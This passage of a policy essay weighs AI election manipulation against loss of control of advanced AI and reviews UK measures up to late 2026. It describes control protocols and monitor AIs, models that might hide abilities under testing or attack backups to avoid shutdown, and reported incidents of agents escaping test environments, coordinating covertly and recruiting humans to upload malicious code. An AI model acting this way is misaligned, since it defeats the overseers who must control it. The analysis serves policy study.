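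Neither survey settles how much weight a government should give to catastrophe. Only 7.6% of the researchers the London team invited responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The team also collected its answers in June and July 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew noted in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Experts in building AI may also not be experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

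### Money and staff

The claim about resources matters most for a security plan, but the evidence for it is thin. The most useful British figures come from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was due to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, while the central team meant to help all of Britain's regulators deal with AI had 23 staff. In November 2023, regulators giving evidence did not seem to know what was happening with that team, and the committee blamed the delay on the government's choice of priorities. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased AI decisions, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists and too little money to build a data science team.

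These figures show that the government spent generously on frontier safety while other work was underfunded, but not that one caused the other. The equality regulator might have been short of money even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

The institute's own history provides somewhat better evidence of displacement. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British AI capability and encourage the adoption of safe models. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and its work on capability and public sector adoption had gone back to the technology department. Concern about safety apparently displaced industrial policy rather than work on elections. The institute later ran the large UK persuasion experiments, so money for frontier safety paid for some of the best evidence on AI manipulation.

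The most important figure would be spending on protection against disinformation before and after 2023. The government declined to give details when the Lords committee asked whether it was expanding that work and similar programmes.

Evidence on charitable grants is equally incomplete. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed to AI safety. But in August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million, up from a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work centred on present harms. Donors can take a year or more to change their priorities, so these grants show only that funding for such work did not suddenly collapse.

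Critics and defenders may also measure distraction differently, either by the share of spending that goes to present harms or by the amount. Suppose a government spends £50 million a year on AI risks, all of it on present harms. Alarm about superintelligence then leads it to spend £120 million a year, split equally between present harms and superintelligence. The share spent on present harms falls from all of the budget to half, but the amount rises by £10 million.

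A small election unit has much less room for such growth. If a team of ten assigned one person to superintelligence without extra funding, it would lose a tenth of its capacity to deal with manipulation. An AI institute with its own budget and specialists could do the same work without taking staff or money from the election unit. This is a good reason to keep loss of control out of an election unit's duties, even for people who think national spending on that risk should rise.

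### The legislative agenda

Catastrophic risk did dominate the two-day Bletchley summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered related subjects, and the fourth covered wider harms to society, including harms to democracy and human rights. But in early 2024 the British government still preferred voluntary arrangements for frontier AI, and it had introduced no bill on catastrophic risk that could have displaced other legislation. Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act, which addresses present harms on the internet, a few days before the summit.

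In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety testing information, and also addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, later said publicly that he had been wrong. He thought that campaigners on safety and campaigners on present harms had often benefited from each other since the order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

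Loi and colleagues worry about a less visible influence. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a funder interested in catastrophic risk had access to an important office, but not that the senator dropped anything as a result. A proper test would compare the hours legislators spent on each subject before and after 2023, along with the bills they abandoned, but no such comparison is available.

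### Cover for companies

In September 2026, Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

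Loi and colleagues explain why warning about extinction might suit AI companies. If AI stays controllable, the companies lose nothing by having warned about it, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. In the meantime, safety research makes a company look responsible. As evidence, they looked at job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. This evidence is weak because the advertisements don't show how many people already worked on each subject or how much the companies spent on it.

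The explanation also doesn't fit everyone who gives these warnings. Franzen reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". An employee who quits and accuses the company of recklessness doesn't help its image. The warnings could also lead governments to adopt measures that directly threaten a company's revenue, such as the powers the Lords committee wanted to suspend the release of a dangerous model.

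A company's support for binding rules is a better guide to its motives than its warnings are. The testing agreements that followed the Bletchley summit were voluntary, and the committee thought it naive to expect them to be enough in the long term. A company that describes extinction as a serious possibility but opposes every enforceable limit on its models gives critics good reason to doubt its motives.

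Even if a company warned about superintelligence to distract from present harms, its motives would be little evidence of the size of the risk, because a warning that serves the company's interests can still be true. Officials deciding whether superintelligence belongs in a security plan should give company forecasts less weight than tests that outsiders can run.

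## Which protective measures serve both purposes

Measures that protect elections and measures that keep people in control of advanced AI overlap mostly in the work of finding out what AI systems are doing. The work of protecting people is largely separate for each purpose, so a government that pursues both may have to take staff from one for the other.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the damage from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a risky way, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Efforts to manage the most advanced AI mostly deal with the first two steps, for instance by training models to refuse dangerous requests. The paper calls for more work on the last three. Society can avoid a harmful use by making it harder or more costly,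 defend against it so that it does less harm, or remedy the harm before its effects spread.

This approach, called adaptation, has worked for other technologies. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks partly to seat belts, speed limits and safety campaigns, according to Bernardi's plain-language account, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Adaptation also matters more as models get cheaper and more people can build them. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that.

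In the election example, someone uses AI to make fake material that leads voters to believe something false, such as the wrong polling date. The wider effect is a result that doesn't reflect what voters want or that they no longer trust. To avoid this, governments can make election interference a crime, and platforms can require proof that a human is behind each account. Defences include public awareness campaigns, detection tools and records of a photo's origin and edits. The remedy is an impartial investigation or, in extreme cases with strong evidence, a new vote. Bernardi and colleagues advise caution about new votes. Romania's annulment of its 2024 election, for example, appears to have deepened public distrust.

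In the example of losing control to AI decision-makers, nobody intends harm. Institutions hand over decisions because AI seems cheaper or better, until it has replaced some board members, policymakers or military commanders. Its work becomes so hard to check that institutions rely on other AI systems to audit it. The first harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The effects could range from biased decisions to an existential catastrophe.

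Regulators could avoid this by keeping AI out of some roles until developers show it is trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. As a defence, the law could protect whistleblowers and require human approval for certain decisions, which a 2023 US bill proposed for nuclear launches. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role, and institutions could pool incident reports to spot patterns of failure.

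No measure appears in both examples. Requiring human approval for nuclear launches doesn't help a voter who has heard a cloned voice, and checking that social media users are human doesn't keep AI out of company decisions. Bernardi and colleagues meant the lists to help people think of measures, so longer lists might overlap more. Their general recommendations do serve both purposes. They include outside scrutiny of AI developers, incident reporting and testing before release, all of which help people learn about AI systems whatever the danger.

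The framework fits loss of control less well than it fits elections. One suggested defence is research to make AI systems act as people wish even when nobody can supervise them. This research changes the AI, not the society around it, so by the framework's own definitions it belongs at the start of the chain. The remedy also assumes that people can still remove the AI.

### Eight measures compared

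| Measure | What it serves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Both | One channel can collect reports of faked candidates and of AI agents that ignore instructions. |
| Independent access to AI companies | Both | Outsiders can check whether a chatbot secretly favours a party and whether a model evades oversight. |
| Identification of AI agents online | Both | It helps platforms find automated accounts and helps network operators block an agent that is causing damage. |
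| Media literacy | Manipulation | It may make voters more careful, but they are not the people who keep AI systems under control. |
| Labels on AI content | Manipulation | They tell people that a video is artificial but do nothing to restrain the system that made it. |
| Researcher access to platform data | Manipulation | It can expose coordinated accounts, but a dangerous model in a laboratory may leave no trace on social media. |
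| Tests for persuasion before release | Both, but competes for staff | Persuasive AI could sway voters or its own overseers, but the same few specialists also test for hacking and self-copying. |
| Limits on training the most capable models | Loss of control, and competes for legislation | They could prevent a dangerous system from existing, but small models can already persuade, and the law would take up time that election bills need. |

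Incident reporting already has some foundations. Jones and De Vrieze note that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents and is working on common standards for reporting them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) suggests letting the public report AI misbehaviour too. He models the idea on "See Something, Say Something", the US campaign that asked people to report possible signs of terrorism, though he admits that the reports it collected had limited accuracy and value. A voter who received a suspicious call and a technician who saw an AI agent give itself new permissions could use the same channel, but different staff would have to follow up on their reports.

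Identifying AI agents works best when their owners cooperate. Jackson recommends that firms log each agent's actions under its own identity, much as they log what employees do, and that infrastructure operators learn to tell agent traffic from other traffic. A covert political operation would have no reason to identify its agents, and an AI system that had escaped its owner might drop its identifier. Requiring proof of humanity would avoid that problem by treating accounts without proof as suspect, but it could make anonymous speech harder.

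Most measures that address only manipulation could fail against AI companions. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) argue in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that people are most open to manipulation by someone they trust and admire. Building such relationships on a large scale used to take too much human effort, but AI companions could do it with little. In one of their scenarios, a person befriends a companion they know is an AI. Someone then gains control of it, perhaps by buying the company, and secretly uses it to change the person's views. Labeling the companion as AI would not help, because the user already knows, and researchers studying public posts would not see the private conversations. An independent inspector at the company might notice the new instructions.

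Nobody yet knows how well AI companions could manipulate people, as Lazar and Cuéllar acknowledge. The weak effect in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion may not carry over to a chatbot that someone considers a friend.

Persuasion tests serve both aims only if their results still hold after release. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model much more persuasive by adding a second model to choose its replies, and a test of the original model would not have measured the increase. Testers also have to divide their time between persuasion and other dangers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the riskiest models to test for both manipulation and loss of control, which at least shifts some of the testing to the companies.

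Media literacy could serve both aims if governments defined it more broadly. Jones and De Vrieze describe it as one of several "limited but necessary" measures for protecting democratic debate. Bernardi and colleagues would also teach industry leaders and other decision-makers what advanced AI can do. A minister who understood how an AI system could fail might be slower to let it decide benefit claims unsupervised. But a course for ministers would have little in common with one that teaches teenagers to check a video's source, so grouping both under "AI literacy" would save little work.

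### The case for a separate plan

One reason to keep loss of control out of the election plan is that emergency plans usually need a trigger, such as the river height at which a council closes a road. The arrival of AGI is a poor trigger because governments have no agreed test for it, and Jackson notes that some experts doubt there will be a recognisable moment when it arrives. Officials could still be arguing over whether a system counted as AGI when they needed to act.

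Election officials also lack the skills. Jones and De Vrieze point out that an election body may be facing its first election in four or five years and may not recognise AI tactics already used abroad. Staff who are still learning to deal with cloned voices are unlikely to know whether a model could evade shutdown.

Governments would also have to decide who is in charge. Jackson observes that emergency responders may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but cutting off a data centre suspected of running a harmful AI agent would be much more complicated. Many customers may share the data centre, and without preparation its operator might be unable to tell in time whose system was responsible. Someone would need legal authority to order a shutdown and would have to practise it with the operators. An election commission is a poor choice for this, and a broad plan shared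 by many departments could leave nobody responsible.

The lack of a test for AGI is the easiest of these problems to solve, because a plan doesn't have to mention AGI. Officials can tie each action to a measurable capability, much as Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to watch for particular abilities. For example, if a model became more persuasive than trained canvassers, the election body could review its rules on campaign chatbots. If a model copied itself to an outside computer during a test, the AI institute could alert emergency planners, who would rehearse a shutdown with data centre operators. Requiring companies to register large training runs would help officials see where new capabilities were likely to appear.

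Such triggers can still go off at the wrong time. The one for persuasion would already have gone off in 2026, when AI beat champion debaters, even though most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. A trigger based only on easily checked tasks could therefore go off too early. A trigger could also fail to go off when it should, if a model detected that it was being tested and hid its ability.

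Measurable triggers would let two separate plans use the same test results. The AI institute would run the tests, and the election body and emergency planners would each act on the results that concerned them. Triggers don't give election officials new skills or settle who is in charge, but this arrangement would provide much of the benefit of a joint plan without giving election staff a job they can't do.

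### Preparing for many possible futures

Capability triggers work only if officials choose the right capabilities to watch. Resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, depends less on predicting what AI will be able to do.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, partly to study how to improve resilience. They expect AI to transform society but think people and organisations will change slowly enough to limit the pace. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore see alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one of many defences. They write that resilience is the most neglected of these defences and "must become central".

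In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to dangerous models is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Open models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so a government might have to license models and control what researchers publish to enforce the restrictions. Even then, a cheaper way to train models could defeat them. Limits on training would face the same problem.

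When harmful programs began spreading across the internet, defenders paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved how they fixed it, rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals and power grids. They concede that the earlier transition was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Against biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

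Kapoor and Narayanan also explain convincingly why governments neglect resilience. It requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to work together, so no single body is clearly responsible for it. A president, by contrast, can restrict AI companies by executive action. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete action from the US federal government even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support.

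Jackson's argument for resilience starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly connected parts, because failures combine in ways nobody foresees. Jackson expects AI agents to add to these "normal accidents". He describes four futures, ranging from one where AI's benefits far exceed the damage to one where the reverse is true. Resilience helps in all of them, and it matters more as the damage grows.

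It could even allow a country that gets advanced AI late to overtake the leader. Jackson illustrates this with a latecomer whose costs from AI accidents are 5% lower. As a made-up example, suppose AI brings the leader £100 billion a year in benefits and £96 billion in damage, so it gains £4 billion a year. The latecomer starts five years later with the same benefits but only £91.2 billion in damage, so it gains £8.8 billion a year. Its total gain overtakes the leader's a little over nine years after the leader started. If the leader's damage were £102 billion, it would lose £2 billion a year while the latecomer gained £3.1 billion. This is encouraging for democracies without a leading AI company, although the result depends on the latecomer eventually getting the same benefits.

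Most resilience measures work whatever caused the damage, as does the UK's planning for lost services, so they suit a plan covering both dangers. Jackson recommends that operators of essential services keep a way to run them without AI. For example, an election office could keep a printed voter register and be ready to count ballots by hand. It could then finish an election if its software failed, whether the cause was a hostile state, a faulty update or an AI agent that nobody could stop. This backup would not help voters who had been deceived during the campaign.

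### Whether resilience works against loss of control

Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme dangers of superintelligence, including human extinction, and the worst of his four futures stops just short of global catastrophe. He says this is not a reason to ignore those dangers, and suggests that preparing for smaller disasters might also help with larger ones.

That may be true of accidents, but an AI system that resisted control would be more like an opponent. A hospital's backup generator works partly because a storm doesn't try to disable it. A capable AI system trying to avoid shutdown might also attack the backups. Recovery also requires that people still be in charge afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some AI risks could cause permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly.

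Much of the disagreement is about how fast and how far AI will advance. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become able to do things Kapoor and Narayanan assume it can't. In a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures Project side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly through superintelligence, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual economic growth like that from earlier technologies. If the faster forecast is right, new defences might not be ready in time.

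Kapoor and colleagues reply that such forecasts ignore how slowly organisations and rules change. That slowness is a good reason to expect AI to take jobs gradually, but it offers less protection against loss of control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An AI system acting against its owners wouldn't have to wait for wider adoption either.

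Resilience is more promising against a limited loss of control. Lazar and Cuéllar warn that states could lose control of AI agents they had built as weapons, and their analysis does not assume AI has become superhuman at research. If such an agent spread through a power company's computers but could not outwit the engineers, the engineers could respond much as they would to a serious cyber attack, by disconnecting parts of the network and running equipment by hand. Limits on how many actions an agent could take per hour would give them more time.

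A government facing an AI system far more capable than its operators would have to rely mainly on measures it had taken before the system existed, such as funding alignment research or limiting the training of the most capable models. Neither measure would do much to protect an election from manipulation.

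## The United Kingdom

The British government takes both AI manipulation and loss of control seriously but handles them separately. A ministerial taskforce, election law and online platform rules deal with interference in democracy. The AI Security Institute and, increasingly, the cyber security authorities deal with AI systems that people might be unable to control. Between October 2025 and November 2026, loss of control went from a few lines in a speech by the head of MI5 to the top of the prime minister's international agenda, while planning against manipulation continued separately.

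### The National Security Strategy

Jones and De Vrieze wanted long-term strategic planning to cover AGI. The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) is an obvious place for that planning, but ministers designed it to last only for the current Parliament, which must end by 2029. Apart from a few longer commitments, such as a spending target for 2035, it includes little planning beyond 2029.

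Its agenda for AI is to build national capacity, speed up adoption and understand the security risks. Much of the detail concerns the first two. The government promises special zones for data centres and at least twenty times as much publicly controlled computing power by 2030. On risk, it mainly promises to keep the AI Security Institute as "a central plank" of its approach.

The strategy also covers interference in democracy. Hostile states spread disinformation, misuse social media and stoke tension between generations, sexes and ethnic groups. The government reports that Chinese interference has increased. The main defence is a register of foreign influence, on which anyone working for Russia or Iran in the UK has to declare their activities or risk prison.

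The government doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or the possibility of losing control of AI anywhere in the document. It does refer to "transformative AI", but as an opportunity, because the first countries to adopt the technology could become dominant. It also promises to prepare for risks from AI or biology that could interact with other threats, without naming any. The passage on disinformation doesn't mention AI, even though researchers had counted 16 viral AI fakes in the previous year's general election.

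The document also puts the two subjects in separate sections. It covers protection against interference under security at home, and the AI Security Institute under national capabilities, as an example of British strength. It never says that an AI system might itself be a threat to democracy.

The institute was already working on loss of control, but the national strategy didn't name that risk. A national strategy helps to settle who is responsible for what, so departments can more easily leave an unnamed risk to one another. This strategy was weak on responsibilities even for the subjects it covered. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, reported "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which aspects of national security. It also found a gap between the strategy's commitments and the government's plans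 for delivering them.

Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who also reviews the country's state threats laws, said in his December 2025 speech *National security* that he was surprised the online world was "not a major thematic" in the strategy. He considers it central to national security and thinks people who compare it with earlier scares about television miss how new it is. His examples included a chatbot that encouraged a man to take a crossbow to Windsor to try to kill the Queen, and a man whom Russia's Wagner Group recruited online to arrange an arson attack on a warehouse holding equipment for Ukraine.

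Hall's criticism is about dangers that already exist, so it supports those who want security policy to catch up with present harms first. His chatbot example is harder to classify because the chatbot influenced someone to attempt violence, but nobody seems to have set out to use it against the Queen, so the case falls outside the usual definition of AI manipulation.

### Protecting elections and public debate

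The Defending Democracy Taskforce, set up in 2022, brings together ministers, officials, police and the intelligence agencies to protect politics from foreign interference. The strategy mentions it in one sentence. The government has renewed the taskforce's mandate and will strengthen safeguards against people and companies that act as fronts for foreign donations. These safeguards are worthwhile, but they defend against hidden money, and AI has made fake voices and fake commenters cheap enough for people with very little money.

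Recent election law has the same emphasis. The Representation of the People Bill, which the government introduced in February 2026, proposed lowering the voting age to 16 and tightening the checks on political donations. The main legal tools against faked recordings are older: the National Security Act 2023, which made foreign interference a crime, and the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with content that amounts to that crime. A platform would therefore have a duty to act if a Russian agent posted a cloned recording of a party leader, but the offence would not cover the same recording made by a British voter as a joke. Most of the viral fakes in the 2024 campaign came from members of the public.

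In July 2025 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had been investigating misinformation after the previous summer's riots, asked for new legislation to cover generative AI platforms. The government refused, arguing that the Online Safety Act already applied to AI-generated content.

Hall's account of the act makes that answer less reassuring. He supports the law in principle but points out that it relies on technology companies and gives the authorities no power to remove content or order its removal. His adviser found a Facebook account that openly claimed to belong to Islamic State and had posted a guide to the deadliest places to stab someone. It had been online for at least a month, even though someone had reported it to Facebook. That post was plainly illegal and full of obvious keywords. A good fake of a politician's voice is neither, and it might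 need to stay online for only a day or two before a vote.

### What the AI Security Institute covers

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Ministers said at the time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The change narrowed the institute's work on societal harms, but the institute continued to study political persuasion, presumably because a hostile state could exploit persuasive AI. A biased system for deciding benefit claims is harder to present as a security problem, although it may affect more people.

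Two of its teams work on loss of control. The control team assumes that an AI system might try to undermine the people supervising it and designs procedures to stop it. In one, a second AI system monitors the first and flags suspicious actions for a person to check. The alignment team funds research into training systems to have the goals people intend, ideally by methods that need little human supervision, because people will not be able to check everything a very capable system does.

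The government also paid the research organisation RAND Europe to study emergencies. Its July 2025 report recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control, which they still lacked, and on how to detect it. It also recommended that developers know in advance whom to alert and how to contain the system.

The institute tests models by agreement with the companies, because no law compels them to cooperate. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and it repeated the promise after winning the election. By June 2025 ministers had reportedly postponed the bill. That December, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one large bill.

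Britain fits poorly with the claim that catastrophic risk takes legislative time away from present harms. In 2025 ministers declined to legislate on generative AI and misinformation, and they also put off legislation on frontier models. The bill they introduced soon afterwards was about elections.

### From MI5's warning to the House of Lords

On 16 October 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, included AI systems that might escape human control in his annual account of threats to the country. He called himself broadly a technology optimist and said he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario. AI might never mean people harm, he said, but it would be "reckless to ignore" its potential to cause harm. He described this as the next frontier, for MI5 and others to think about now with the years ahead in mind.

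MPs and peers asked ministers about the warning. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, replied on 5 November that the misuse of AI or loss of control over it "poses serious risks". Two days later Baroness Lloyd, answering for the technology department, wrote that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". The technology minister Kanishka Narayan used the same words in December.

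This is almost exactly what Jones and De Vrieze had recommended, and it has a similar weakness. Lloyd was asked whether the government had carried out a risk assessment of superintelligent AI and national security. She described the institute's job of gathering evidence on such risks, but did not say whether an assessment existed. Ministers did not tell Parliament until February that the technology department's risk register included loss-of-control scenarios.

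By then the House of Lords had taken up the subject. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on MI5's warning, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and lead efforts for an international ban. He thought there might be only five years to act, and Baroness Cass feared there were fewer. Lord Goldsmith said a ban could be enforced because the most advanced AI depends on chips that very few machines in the world can make. Governments could monitor the chip supply, he said, and perhaps require emergency shutdown mechanisms in data centres.

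Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, proposed an international moratorium. His best argument, which he credited to Baroness Harding, was that a limit can be set before anyone is able to break it. In the 1980s, a committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, although they could then keep embryos alive for only two. Hunt thinks the resulting limit later gave British research an advantage. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can count days but nobody has an agreed way to tell when an AI system is approaching superintelligence.

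Some peers who accepted the danger doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president and might obstruct others. According to Hansard, Lord Tarassenko concluded, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested two steps that would do less than a moratorium but that Britain could take alone: an ethics commission and a consultation on whether the law should require companies to submit their models for testing.

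Other peers thought different problems were more urgent. Baroness Kidron warned that long before any dramatic accident, Britain could come to depend on foreign-owned systems that it could neither inspect nor give up. She wanted British control over the systems that shape defence, policing, health and "democratic decision-making". Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical about AGI and talked about a power cut in Berlin that had affected 45,000 households. Lord Stevenson came closest to the distraction claim. He noted that AI was already disrupting the media and doubted that Ofcom, the online safety regulator, could meet its existing obligations, let alone deal with superintelligence. But he wanted to know who would regulate superintelligence, and didn't conclude that ministers should ignore it.

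Ministers acknowledged the issue without committing themselves. On 26 January, the government said people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether it was achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February, Lord Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard). If that forecast is right, superintelligence could arrive within about a year of the next general election.

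The institute tested two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, and the US government then abruptly had them withdrawn. In a Lords exchange on 16 June, one peer said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or block such releases. The minister replied that regulators for each sector were best placed to understand the risks. Regulation by sector works well for an AI system that reads medical scans, since a health regulator can recognise a bad reading, but a general-purpose model that evades its operators doesn't belong to any one sector.

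### The campaign to ban superintelligence

Much of this pressure came through ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Fairfax and Hunt each acknowledged that it helped them prepare for their debates. Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported in Fortune that by July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers supported its campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Berger, a leader of the campaign, also wants serious investment in British AI because the country relies on American and Chinese models. Banning superintelligence while investing in AI requires a way to tell where useful AI ends and superintelligence begins.

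The Labour MP Alex Sobel had already proposed a limited measure that would let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It would have been part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the government's planned law to protect essential services. In a July article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that no country could possess superintelligence as a weapon, because it would be "a threat actor in its own right". On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

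According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the organisation wrote its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The published draft defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't mention the system's intelligence.

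This spares planners from having to decide whether a machine is cleverer than people, a question that has troubled them. But the surest proof that a system can overpower the police would come only after it had done so. The list of authorities also leaves out Parliament, the courts and the Electoral Commission. An AI system that could swing an election would be covered only if a court accepted that doing so subverted the government or another listed authority.

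To catch dangerous systems earlier, the draft superintelligence bill lists four skills as warning signs: hacking, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology and manipulating people. It defines manipulation narrowly as a system's ability, with no more than nominal human direction, to get people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger public safety, public health or national security. The definition excludes opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression.

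An AI system that talks a technician into disabling a safety monitor would probably show the skill that the bill's drafters had in mind, but one that talks thousands of voters into changing their minds about immigration probably would not, even if everything it told them was false. The drafters had good reason for this exemption, because a law against machines that change political opinions could easily end up banning political argument. But the exemption means the bill would not cover most election manipulation.

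The powers in the draft are sweeping:

- **Development:** building superintelligence, whether deliberately or recklessly, would be a crime, and so would operating it. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.
- **Research by AI:** it would be an offence to have AI systems carry out AI research if they shaped its aims or methods without a person's approval at each important stage.
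- **Computing power:** ministers could require major suppliers to record who uses their computing capacity and for what, and suppliers would have to report suspected offences.
- **Training:** developers would have to take precautions against improving the four warning skills, for example by filtering the data they train on.

The bill's rule on research by AI could have the most immediate effect, because leading companies already use AI to help build their next models, and one of them, Google DeepMind, is based in London. A British ban would not stop the same work in California, and companies could move their research abroad. The bill would therefore also oblige the government to seek an international agreement.

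The bill has little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that these rarely pass because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government doesn't consider a ban the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower measures on national security.

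Sobel briefly connected the two concerns when he told MPs that an uncontrolled superintelligence could seize critical infrastructure and run "sophisticated influence operations", according to Out-Law. He was describing a machine that manipulates the public for its own purposes, whereas the Defending Democracy Taskforce exists to look for foreign states and their proxies.

### After the change of prime minister

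Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the technology department and made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet. Labour remained in power, but the government's tone on loss of control changed quickly.

Part of the reason was a series of incidents that summer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself had gone well beyond what their operators intended. One used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Hundreds of others coordinated for several days through unintended channels. Some tried to get real people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code to the internet.

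Narayan noted that all the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that some of the models had been told they were in a simulation. He thought that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The incidents are still the best British evidence so far for the argument from continuity, which holds that persuasion is one way an AI system could get around human control, for example by finding a person to upload a file that it can't upload itself.

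The government treated the incidents as a cyber security problem. It committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a team that can respond to incidents caused by AI agents. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how companies could report near misses. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing into "the age of super intelligence" and promised to legislate wherever necessary.

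Burnham went further on 30 November, when he read senior MPs parts of a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The government published the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026), and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange with the MPs. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. It added that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

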